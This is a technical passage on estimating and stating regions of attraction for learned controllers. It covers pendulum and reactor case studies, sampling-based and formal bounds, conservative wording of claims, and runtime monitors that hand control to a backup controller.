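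For many loops, this bound holds only for small disturbances and for starts inside some region. Adding a disturbance d to the scalar example gives dx/dt = −x + x³ + d. If d varies between −0.1 and 0.1, every start within 0.945 of zero ends up within about 0.101 of it. The disturbance shrinks the radius of the guaranteed region from 1 to 0.945, and the state no longer converges to zero. A constant disturbance stronger than 0.385 leaves no stable equilibrium, and x diverges from almost every start.

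### Two pendulum policies in the laboratory

In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran tested this kind of mismatch on hardware. They trained two policies to balance a pendulum on a motor-driven cart, using the same algorithm, reward and network architecture but different models. The detailed model includes friction and the full nonlinear equations. The linear model neglects damping and some rotational inertia, and approximates the motion near the upright position. A training episode ended if the cart moved more than 0.2 m from the centre of its track or the pendulum tilted by more than 0.2 radians.

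Both policies balanced the pendulum in simulation. The policy trained on the linear model also succeeded when Xu and Tran simulated it on the detailed model, although the cart swung slightly past its 0.2 m limit. They then recorded five runs of each policy on the real cart. Each run started with the cart at rest near the centre and the pendulum raised slowly upright.

The policy trained on the linear model never settled, even without disturbances. In one run the pendulum fell within 5 seconds, and in another the cart left the track after about 4 seconds. In two runs the pendulum stayed up for more than 40 seconds while the cart shook rapidly. In the last run, the pendulum looked well balanced for 15 seconds, but then the cart drifted and left the track after almost 30 seconds. The policy trained on the detailed model stabilised the pendulum and recovered from taps of up to about 14 degrees,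 though more slowly after clockwise taps.

The contrast is large but comes from a small sample. Even five successes in five runs would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Xu and Tran also tested only one network per model, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the model from chance variation between training runs.

The cause of the failures is less certain than Xu and Tran conclude. They attribute the failures to the neglected cart damping, which a sensitivity analysis ranked fifth of 12 parameters for the loop with the failing policy and ninth for the loop with the successful one. But the failing policy had worked in simulation on the detailed model, which includes that damping at its estimated value. Something else must have contributed, such as an error in the estimate, or the signal noise and delay also mentioned in the paper.

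Xu and Tran then estimated the regions by simulation. They drew starting states from a box extending 0.2 m, 10 m/s, 0.2 radians and 10 radians per second either side of zero, and simulated each for 40 seconds. A start passed if the pendulum stayed within 0.05 radians of upright during the final second and the cart never moved more than 0.2 m from the centre. This test excludes starts that break the cart's position limit, even if the pendulum settles upright, and includes starts from which the pendulum keeps shaking within 0.05 radians of upright.

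| Model used for training | Model used for simulation | Starts that passed, out of 80,979 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 26,583 | 33% |
| Linear | Detailed | 16,318 | 20% |
| Detailed | Detailed | 46,178 | 57% |

The first policy succeeded from almost two-fifths fewer starts when tested on the better model. These shares are biased estimates of volume because Xu and Tran began with 5,000 uniform starts, then sampled around the successful ones at increasing distances to find the outer edge. A uniform sample would give much lower shares, since a cart that starts at the centre at 10 m/s reaches its limit in about 0.02 seconds, and so large parts of the box fail under any policy. The ranking of the three loops is more informative because all were tested from the same starts, but it could still favour whichever loop supplied most of the successful starts that guided the sampling.

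The search also left some starts near the setpoint untested. Xu and Tran assume that the policies succeed there because they succeed from the surrounding starts. That is plausible for the simulated loops, but on the real cart the policy trained on the linear model failed from starts close to the setpoint.

### What tracking tests on the reactor measure

Torraca Neto and colleagues tested policies from four reinforcement-learning algorithms on the unstable reactor, with and without stability penalties in training. They varied the feed concentration and temperature during training and added measurement noise of 0.1 per cent. They then evaluated each policy over 20 episodes from identical starting conditions, raising the noise from zero to 0.5 per cent (about 1.75 K at 350 K) and changing the setpoint halfway through each episode.

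Without the penalties, PPO and SAC overshot and oscillated after the setpoint change. With them, overshoot and variability fell for all four algorithms. All 20 runs started from the same state, so they are useful evidence about tracking from that state under moderate noise, but they don't map a region. A policy could track well from there and fail from a state 5 K hotter. The runs also don't give a probability of return from the tested state, because each noise level had only one run. The score was the squared temperature error, with no pass/fail criterion.

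For the three algorithms that learn from stored experience, the penalty meant to enforce a Lyapunov decrease compares the network's values for the same batch of samples before and after a training update. It doesn't measure whether the value decreases from one state to the next along a trajectory, so it doesn't establish a region of attraction.

Later tests have a similar limit. *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks* (Braniff and Tian, 2026) reports tracking errors for policies started from random operating points on the same reactor benchmark. The best standard algorithm, TD3, ended 0.035 from the target concentration, so a return test with a tolerance of 0.01 would reject it. On a system of four connected water tanks, the standard algorithms drove the plant to infeasible states from some random starts during training. Braniff and Tian left PPO out of the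 results for this reason, but did not report how many starts failed or where they were.

### Sampling plants as well as states

An engineer can include parameter error by drawing new plant parameters for every run. In *Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch*, Brzeski, Lazarek and colleagues (2016) draw the starting state and an uncertain parameter together, divide the parameter's range into bands, and report the fraction of successful runs in each band. They applied this to a shaken mass with a pendulum that absorbs its vibration. In scaled units, 97.1 per cent of runs reached the wanted motion when the shaking frequency was between 1.8 and 2.0, and all of them did when it was between 1.95 and 2.05. The bands show how precisely an operator has to set the frequency.

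The parameter distribution has to include the correlations between parameters. In the reactor, lowering E/R by 1 per cent raises the reaction rate at 350 K by 28 per cent if k₀ stays the same. But engineers usually fit both values to the same measured rates. If k₀ is adjusted to keep the rate at 350 K correct, the same change in E/R alters the rate at 355 K by only 0.35 per cent. Drawing the two values independently would therefore include many plants that are inconsistent with the measurements.

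The fraction of successful runs is an average over plants and starts, so it can be high even when the robust region, the set of starts that return to zero under every plant, is very small. Take the plant dx/dt = x³ + u with u = −gx, where the actuator gain g is uncertain. Its region of attraction runs from −√g to √g. Suppose that nine of ten equally likely plants have a gain of at least 1, while the tenth has a nearly seized actuator with g = 0.04. If starts are drawn uniformly from strictly between −1 and 1, every start returns to zero under the first nine plants, but only those within 0.2 of zero do so under the tenth. On average, 92 per cent of runs succeed, but only 20 per cent of the starts return under all ten plants.

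With two states, the intersection of the plants' regions can be small even when each region is large. If the starts fill a disc of radius 1, divided into ten equal sectors, each of ten plants might fail in a different sector, except within 0.2 of the centre. Every plant then returns from 90.4 per cent of the starts, and every start returns under at least nine plants, but the starts that return under all ten fill only 4 per cent of the disc.

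*Network-induced multistability* (2018) describes this insensitivity to worst cases as both the advantage and the drawback of sampling-based measures. An average is appropriate if the engineer will build many plants and can accept some failures, but an engineer with one plant of unknown parameters needs to know which starting states are safe whatever those parameters turn out to be.

A joint test of starts and plants still limits the share of starts that fail under many plants. If 1,000 random pairs of start and plant all return, then with 95 per cent confidence at most 0.3 per cent of all pairs fail. In that case, at most 3 per cent of starts fail under more than a tenth of the plants, because a larger share would push the overall failure rate above 0.3 per cent.

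### Intersections and worst cases

To estimate the robust region, the engineer simulates each starting state under every plant in a sample and keeps only those that return under all of them. Adding plants can only shrink the result, so a finite sample tends to overstate the robust region. With the actuator gains above, a sample of ten random plants has a 35 per cent chance of missing the seized actuator, and it takes 29 plants to have a 95 per cent chance of including it.

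Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, derive explicit sample sizes for such worst-case estimates. Suppose the engineer simulates 299 random plants from a single start and records the highest temperature each one reaches. With 95 per cent confidence, at most 1 per cent of all plants would exceed the highest of these temperatures. The required sample size doesn't depend on the number of uncertain parameters, but the plants in that 1 per cent could exceed the recorded maximum by any amount.

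An optimiser can instead search for the worst plant directly, varying the plant parameters along with the starting state. If any combination of the two fails, that starting state is not in the robust region. Simulating only the extreme parameter values is not always enough, because an intermediate value can produce the worst trajectory.

If a candidate Lyapunov function V doesn't depend on the uncertain parameters, checking it at their extreme values can be enough. When the parameters enter the closed-loop equation linearly, the worst rate of change of V at any state occurs at a corner of the parameter box. Feed temperature, feed concentration and jacket heat transfer all enter the reactor's equations linearly, so eight corners cover every combination. These parameters also move the equilibrium, so the check has to leave out a set around the setpoint that contains all the shifted equilibria.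 Using the same V for all parameter values also covers parameters that change during a run, which simulations with constant parameters do not.

Proof methods apply the same idea without sampling. *Region of Attraction Estimation Using Invariant Sets and Rational Lyapunov Functions* (2016) defines the robust region as the states that return to the equilibrium for every fixed parameter value, assuming the equilibrium is the same for all values. *Robust Region-of-Attraction Estimation* (Topcu, Packard and colleagues, 2010) uses parameter-independent Lyapunov functions for polynomial systems and refines the parameter range step by step to make the estimate less conservative. *Stability region estimation for systems with unmodeled dynamics*, also by Topcu, Packard and colleagues, covers unmodelled dynamics such as a neglected lag, assuming only a limit on how strongly the missing part can respond.

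*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) extended this approach to learned controllers. It gives an ellipsoid of safe starts for a neural policy that steers a four-state vehicle model. The ellipsoid is valid for any linear actuator error with a gain of at most 10 per cent, and a tighter description of the network's activation functions made it about 1.9 times as large. The theory requires the error to vanish at the setpoint and any hidden state in the error to start at zero, so it doesn't cover an actuator that is still moving when the run begins. *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability* (2021) instead computes a safe set that is valid for any controller whose Lipschitz constant is below a limit.

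More recently, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* trained controllers to satisfy the Lyapunov conditions for every model consistent with noisy measurements. This accounts only for uncertainty about the plant that comes from the data, so sensor noise and feed disturbances during operation need a separate analysis.

### The probability of return

With random disturbances, as with random actions, each start has a probability of return instead of a single label. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) defines the p-region of attraction as the set of starts from which the state converges to the setpoint with probability at least p, so the region's edge depends on the choice of p.

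Their lower bound on the probability uses a Lyapunov function V whose expected value decreases everywhere in the set V < c₂ except at the setpoint. To leave the set, the state has to reach V = c₂. Since the expected value of V never exceeds its starting value V(x₀), the probability of leaving is at most V(x₀)/c₂. The state therefore stays inside and converges with probability at least

1 − V(x₀)/c₂

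The scalar example with noise proportional to the state is dx = (−x + x³)dt + 0.5x dB, where B is Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random noise. The expected rate of change of V = x² is −1.75x² + 2x⁴, which is negative for nonzero x with x² below 0.875, so c₂ is 0.875. There is also a formula for the exact probability for this loop.

| Start | Without noise | Probability of return | Lower bound from V |
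|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Returns | 99% | 71% |
| 0.7 | Returns | 92% | 44% |
| 0.9 | Returns | 69% | 7% |
| 1.0 | Stays at 1 | 53% | None |
| 1.1 | Diverges | 38% | None |

The 95 per cent region extends to about 0.64, but the bound guarantees that probability only up to 0.21. With a quadratic V, the states guaranteed a 95 per cent chance fill 5 per cent of the set V < c₂ in two dimensions but only about 0.01 per cent in six.

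Su and colleagues combine a quadratic function V near the setpoint with a neural function W farther out. W gives a lower bound on the probability that a trajectory starting at x₀ reaches the set V ≤ c₁ without leaving a larger set W < β₂, and V gives a lower bound on the probability that it converges from there. Multiplying the two bounds gives a return probability of at least (1 − c₁/c₂)(1 − W(x₀)/β₂). A formal solver checks the conditions on both functions, so the bound doesn't depend on how accurately the network was trained.

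For a noisy Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, the neural function gave a larger verified region than quadratic or sum-of-squares functions, and this region extended beyond the edge of the deterministic region. From one start outside that edge, more than 10 per cent of 10,000 simulated trajectories converged. Su and colleagues suggest that noise can stabilise the system, but the scalar example shows that the same noise can also stop trajectories that start inside the edge from converging. The largest set they aim to capture contains every start with a positive probability of return, which in the scalar example is the whole line. The regions for high values of p are more useful to an engineer.

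The example has two states and no learned controller. For a larger plant, an engineer can estimate the probability at each starting point from repeated runs, but with 100 runs per point the standard error can be up to 5 percentage points.

The definition also assumes that the noise vanishes at the setpoint. Sensor noise and feed disturbances persist there, so the state never converges and the p-region is empty for every positive p. Schoellig and colleagues give a weaker condition that still applies. If the expected change in V over one step is at most −ℓ(x) + c, the long-run average of the cost ℓ is at most c. For the earlier example of a randomised policy (10 per cent decay per step, noise of 0.05), V = x² gives ℓ = 0.19x² and c = 0.0025. The condition then limits the typical deviation to √(0.0025/0.19) ≈ 0.11, which matches the value found earlier.

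This average doesn't prevent an occasional large excursion. In a nonlinear loop with unbounded noise, a rare sequence of noise values can eventually push the state out of the region, so the engineer has to state a time limit and estimate the probability of staying inside until then. The risk also accumulates over repeated disturbances. In an example by Schultz and colleagues, the system returned from 98.74 per cent of random disturbances. If it has time to settle between disturbances, its chance of returning from all of 50 disturbances is 53 per cent.

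### A region for each setpoint

Changing the setpoint changes the closed loop, so each setpoint has its own region of attraction. The old steady state becomes the starting state for the new loop, and the change succeeds only if that state lies inside the new region. If the plant has limits, the state must also lie in the part of the new region from which trajectories stay within those limits.

With the parameter values used here, Braniff and Tian's target of c_A = 0.877 corresponds to the reactor's cool equilibrium near 324 K, which is stable without control. The setpoint at 350 K is unstable, so good performance at the cool equilibrium is only weak evidence of good performance there.

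Suppose the reactor is at rest at the cool setpoint and an operator switches to the 350 K controller described above. The controller calls for the warmest coolant, and the temperature reaches 355 K in less than a minute. The concentration is still about 0.7 mol/L, well above the 0.51 mol/L at which the coldest coolant could stop the rise, so the reactor exceeds its limit. If the reactor starts from the steady state at 345 K instead, its temperature peaks just below 355 K under the same controller, within the limit. An operator may therefore be able to make a large setpoint change in several small steps, if each steady state lies inside the constraint-respecting region of the next setpoint.

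*Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems* searches for failures by dividing the range of setpoints into parts and simulating pairs of starting state and setpoint to find trajectories that leave the permitted region. An engineer using random sampling can also include the setpoint by adding it to the sampled variables. As with uncertain parameters, the average over setpoints can hide a setpoint with a small region of attraction, so the engineer also needs the results for each part of the range.

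## How conservatively to state the result

Operators and reviewers often see an estimated region summarized in a single sentence or plot. "The reactor recovers from these states" could be based on a thousand simulations or on a proof, so the wording has to show which.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

The claims in this table concern the simulated loop. A claim about the real plant also needs an allowance for model error.

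| Evidence | Strongest claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Returned fraction of random starts | Between a and b per cent of this box returns, at 95% confidence | Which states return |
| Traced edge | The label changes between these neighbouring tested states | Everything between and beyond the tested lines |
| Sampled Lyapunov level | V decreased at every sampled state below this level | How many states fail to return |
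| Region tested on held-out samples | At most x per cent of this region fails, at 95% confidence | Where the failing states are |
| Region covered by cells with a margin | Every state in this region returns, if the Lipschitz constant is a true bound | Whether the constant and the model are right |
| Formally verified region | Every state in this region returns, or reaches the small set left out of the check | Whether the model is right and the software sound |

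A sampled Lyapunov level supports a weaker claim than it seems to. As Malik and colleagues note, most trajectories can diverge even if V decreases everywhere except on a small set. The earlier loop dx/dt = −x(x² − 0.52)(x² − 0.54) with V = x² shows a milder case. V increases in only 1.4 per cent of the interval from −1 to 1, but 28 per cent of the starting points in that interval never converge to zero. To bound the share of starting points that fail, the engineer has to simulate trajectories.

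Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, apply extreme value theory to sampled rates of change of V. The theory extrapolates from the largest values in a sample, which lets them put an upper confidence limit on the highest rate of change. The limit depends on assumptions about the sampling and about the shape of the function near its maximum. If no sample comes near a narrow peak, there are no large values to extrapolate from.

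Formal results need careful wording too. Malik and colleagues call their inner region "verified, not proved" because the check relies on the accuracy of a mathematical library and on a 1 per cent reduction of the level. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* describes its certificates as formal, but the part of each certificate that covers states next to the setpoint uses the largest curvature of the closed-loop equations found at sampled states, and the true maximum could be higher. The check for the levitated iron ball passes with a factor of about 1.5 to spare, so the claim should mention this sampled step.

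### Choosing a safety margin

The level can start at the lowest value of V at a failing sample, but it usually has to be lowered from there, because other failing states tend to have slightly lower values. Malik and colleagues drew a million fresh samples for each of 12 trained estimates and lowered the level whenever a sample failed their decrease test, which happened in seven of them. In one quadrotor estimate, the level fell from 0.39 to 0.25. When they tested the combined estimates with a further million starts for each of the three systems, they still found one unsafe start per system.

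The engineer should set the level below the lowest value of V found at a failing sample. Repeating the search with independent samples shows how much that lowest value varies. Reducing the level further removes a larger share of the volume in higher dimensions. For a quadratic V, multiplying the level by 0.9 shrinks the region by about 5 per cent along each axis, which removes 10 per cent of the area with two state variables and 27 per cent of the volume with six.

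Model error needs a separate allowance. If the real plant's rate of change can differ from the model's by up to d, the rate of change of V can differ by up to ‖∇V‖d, so the check must require V to fall faster than ‖∇V‖d in the model. In the scalar example with V = x² and d = 0.1, the usable level drops from 1 to 0.89, and trajectories are guaranteed only to reach a small set around zero.

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* builds a similar allowance into training. For a pendulum whose measured rates of change were wrong by up to 0.01, the stricter condition held outside a small ball, for angles within 3.14 radians of upright and speeds up to 2 radians per second in either direction. But the method assumes the engineer knows which terms can appear in the plant's equations, so an unmodelled actuator lag would need a further allowance.

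How far to shrink also depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose a false inclusion costs C_I, a false exclusion costs C_E, and a state near the edge has a probability p of failing. Including it is worthwhile only if

p < C_E / (C_I + C_E)

If a runaway reactor is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary handover to a backup controller, the learned controller should keep control only where its failure probability p is below about 0.1 per cent. The average over the region is the wrong number to compare with this threshold, because failure can be more likely in some parts of the region than in others. If the controller fails from 0.1 per cent of a region, and all those starting states lie in an outer shell with a tenth of the volume, it fails from 1 per cent of the shell. The engineer can draw starts from the shell alone and remove the shell from the region if its failure rate is too high.

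### What caution costs

Malik and colleagues measured how much of the simulated region each kind of estimate includes. Their controllers follow a path instead of holding a setpoint and are not neural, but the larger estimates use a neural network.

| System | Quadratic function, verified | Quadratic function, tested on samples | Neural function, tested on samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle on a circle | 6.4% | 8.3% | 72.0% |
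| Unicycle on a sine curve | 1.1% | 2.1% | 83.4% |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.1% |

Requiring a proof shrinks the estimate only slightly here. With the same quadratic function, replacing verification with sampling gains at most 2 percentage points. Most of the loss comes from using a function simple enough to verify, because its sublevel sets reach a plant limit long before they fill the region. For the quadrotor, the verifier checked 21 million cells in an hour and certified almost nothing.

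Sampling also shrank the estimated region for the quadrotor, because a few failing samples kept the level between 0.12 and 0.25. Even the exact function that the network approximates would cover only 46.8 per cent of the region at those levels, compared with 80.5 per cent at a level of 0.9. Better training could therefore recover more of the region without weakening the test.

The neural controller for the iron ball, published in August 2026, shows a similar shortfall. The test box allows the air gap to vary by 1.5 mm around a target of 7 mm. In the slice of this box that the paper plots, V also decreases outside the guaranteed sublevel set, but the paper gives no areas. To measure how much the guarantee leaves out, the engineer would have to simulate trajectories that start outside the guaranteed set.

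Part of that loss may come from the box, because the guaranteed set must fit inside it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli eased a similar limit by adding verified rings to their box. A larger box or a better-shaped V is worth trying before accepting weaker evidence.

### Errors that make a statement too strong

An engineer who redraws the region after seeing failures can't test the new region on the same samples, and needs to draw a new sample once the region is final. Suppose 1 per cent of a region fails and a test of 3,000 starts finds 30 failures. Cutting a tiny hole around each failure leaves no recorded failures among the other 2,970 starts, but almost 1 per cent of the region still fails. *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) makes its guarantee conditional on a region that does not depend on the evaluation samples. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe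 Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) similarly requires the test scenarios to be independent of the control law.

The one exception is when the engineer commits beforehand to lowering a single level until no failing sample remains inside. The bound for level adjustment then still applies. With 3,000 starts from the original region, the remaining failures fill at most 0.1 per cent of the original region at 95 per cent confidence. If the smaller region keeps 80 per cent of the volume, at most 0.125 per cent of the smaller region fails.

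An engineer who keeps redrawing the region and testing it until one test is clean may end up accepting a bad region, even with new samples for each test. A region in which 0.1 per cent of states fail has a 5 per cent chance of passing a test of 3,000 starts. If each redrawn region is equally bad, the chance that at least one passes within 14 attempts is 51 per cent. To correct for this, the engineer can divide the accepted 5 per cent risk among the attempts, allowing 2.5 per cent for the first, 1.25 per cent for the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5 per cent. The third attempt then needs about 5,100 clean runs to support the same 0.1 per cent bound.

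The sample size also needs to be fixed in advance. *Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems with Latent States and Polynomial Dynamics* (2025) points out that a larger test set gives a stronger guarantee but is more likely to contain a violation, and the paper's pass rule allows none. If the true failure rate is 0.02 per cent, a test of 3,000 starts has a 55 per cent chance of showing no failures, and a test of 30,000 has a 0.25 per cent chance. Planning to allow a few failures and report the binomial limit avoids the temptation to stop early.

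Choosing the best of many trained policies has the same effect as repeated testing. If 20 policies each fail from 0.1 per cent of starts, and the engineer tests each on its own 3,000 starts, the chance that at least one shows no failures is 64 per cent. The engineer can either test the chosen policy on new starts or divide the accepted risk of a wrong bound by 20, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate of a policy with no observed failures from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

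Similar care is needed when a run has several pass criteria. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) gives a guarantee that still holds after choosing among several controllers, but it covers each performance measure separately and doesn't guarantee that a new run will satisfy all of them together. For a region of attraction, it's simpler to count a run as a pass only if it both returns and stays within the limits.

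Undecided runs are easy to leave out because they look like missing data. If 2,940 of 3,000 runs return and 60 are undecided, dropping the 60 gives an apparent upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. Counting them as failures gives about 2.5 per cent. Malik and colleagues count undecided runs in their reference simulation as outside the region. An engineer can also simulate only the undecided runs for longer, provided that a run counts as returned only once it enters a terminal set, because more simulation can't change the label of a run that has returned.

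A conservative average also counts training runs that produce no usable result. Ledesma Martin and Pauli trained each type of controller and candidate from five random seeds and counted failed runs as an area of zero. For one type of candidate, leaving out the failed run would have raised the mean certified area for the pendulum from 212 to 264.

Their results also show why an estimate shouldn't carry over to a retrained policy. With another type of candidate, the five seeds gave a mean certified area of 112 and a maximum of 351. The largest region is valid for the policy it was verified with, because picking the largest doesn't weaken its proof, but it is little guide to the next policy trained the same way. After retraining, the engineer can keep the old region as a candidate, rerun the starts that failed before, and then test the new policy on fresh starts. The same test is needed after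 a change to the control interval, the input limits or the precision of the network's weights.

### A model statement for the reactor

The following example uses illustrative numbers and includes the details needed to repeat the test:

> At 95 per cent confidence, less than 0.1 per cent of region A, by volume, fails under policy version 14. Region A contains all states with V ≤ 0.8, where V is version 3 of the learned function. The setpoint is 0.5 mol/L and 350 K. After fixing the policy, the region and the sample size, we drew 3,000 starts uniformly from region A. We simulated each for up to 20 minutes in simulator version 6, using the policy's mean action, a control interval of one second and coolant between 285 and 315 K, without disturbances or measurement noise. A run passed if it entered the terminal set without leaving region A or the range from 345 to 355 K. All 3,000 runs passed.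 We had not tested this region before and did not use these starts to choose the policy. The result does not cover any other policy version, setpoint or distribution of starts.

In this deterministic loop, a given start either always returns or always fails, so the 99.9 per cent bound describes how much of the region returns, not the chance that each start will. If real disturbances mostly push the reactor towards high temperatures, the engineer should repeat the test with starts drawn from the states those disturbances produce.

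A second test can cover plant error by drawing the feed temperature, reaction rate and jacket heat transfer along with each start. Four failures in 3,000 such runs would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 0.31 per cent of start-plant pairs fail. This should be reported as a separate result because it averages over plants.

*Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers* (2026) makes a statement of this kind for a learned controller. It requires 145,087 closed-loop experiments and bounds two measures, one for stability and one for the plant's limits. For each measure, there is 99.9999 per cent confidence that a new experiment has at most a one in 10,000 chance of doing worse than a stated value. The chance of doing worse on at least one measure can therefore be as high as two in 10,000. A single pass-or-fail test would need about 138,000 runs, all of them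 passes, to establish a bound of one in 10,000 at the same confidence.

### Using the region in operation

During operation, a monitor can compare the plant's state with an estimated region of attraction and switch to a backup controller when the state nears the region's edge. The backup must be able to recover from the state in which it takes over, so the monitor needs the backup's region, regardless of how much is known about the learned controller's region.

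An estimate of a region of attraction may not be invariant, even though the region itself is. If trajectories can move away from the setpoint before they return, as in the linear loop used earlier, a monitor that uses a disc around the setpoint could hand over control during a successful recovery. If the estimate ignores the plant's limits, the monitor could fail to hand over control when the reactor passes 355 K. A monitor therefore needs an invariant set within the limits, or at least a region for the backup that respects them. The model statement tests for invariance and for the limits by failing any run that leaves region A or the temperature range.

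One fixed region for all operating conditions can force early handovers. In October 2026, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, described a way to build the region while the system runs. Their robot has to stay within 1 m of a path, and its state consists of its sideways distance from the path and its heading error. The backup is a conventional path-following controller:

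1. Before operation, verify an ellipsoid of states around the path from which the backup converges at every permitted path curvature.
2. Divide the curvatures into bins. For each bin, compute bounds on all trajectories from each cell of states, and keep the cell if they stay within 1 m of the path and reach the ellipsoid within 3.5 seconds.
3. During operation, estimate the curvature of the path ahead and intersect the regions for the matching bins.
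4. Predict where the main controller's next action would take the robot, and hand over if that state lies outside the region of every available backup.

Intersecting only the relevant bins gives a region at least as large as intersecting all of them. Preparation took about 100 minutes per backup configuration. Each decision on the robot took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control interval.

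Jäger and colleagues claim that recovery is also guaranteed if the curvature changes between bins on the way back, but the intersection doesn't establish this. Each bin's calculation assumes that the curvature stays in that bin, and by the time it changes, the robot may have left the region for the next bin. In 4,000 simulated runs with changing curvature and a deliberately reversed steering command, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m from the path. This is good evidence for the tested paths, but a proof would need a set invariant under every bin's dynamics.

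In those simulations, which used the same simplified equations as the region calculation, predicting one control step ahead was enough. On the real robot, with similar faults, the robot strayed between 5.4 and 11.4 m with one-step prediction across the nine combinations of backup and curvature. With ten steps, it exceeded the 1 m limit in two combinations. Only a 15-step prediction (0.75 seconds) kept it within the limit in all nine, with a maximum deviation of 0.68 m. The longer prediction acts as a safety margin for wheel slip, delays and other effects missing from the model.

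The 15-step tests included 70 handovers without a violation. Even if the handovers were independent, this result would be consistent with a violation rate of up to 4.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Jäger and colleagues then used the monitor with a neural controller trained to copy a human driver, predicting 12 steps ahead. Excluding handovers at the start and end of the track, the backup took over three times in three runs, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path. These runs are evidence that the monitor works on that track, but they don't establish a region of attraction for the neural controller, because the calculated region is for the backup.
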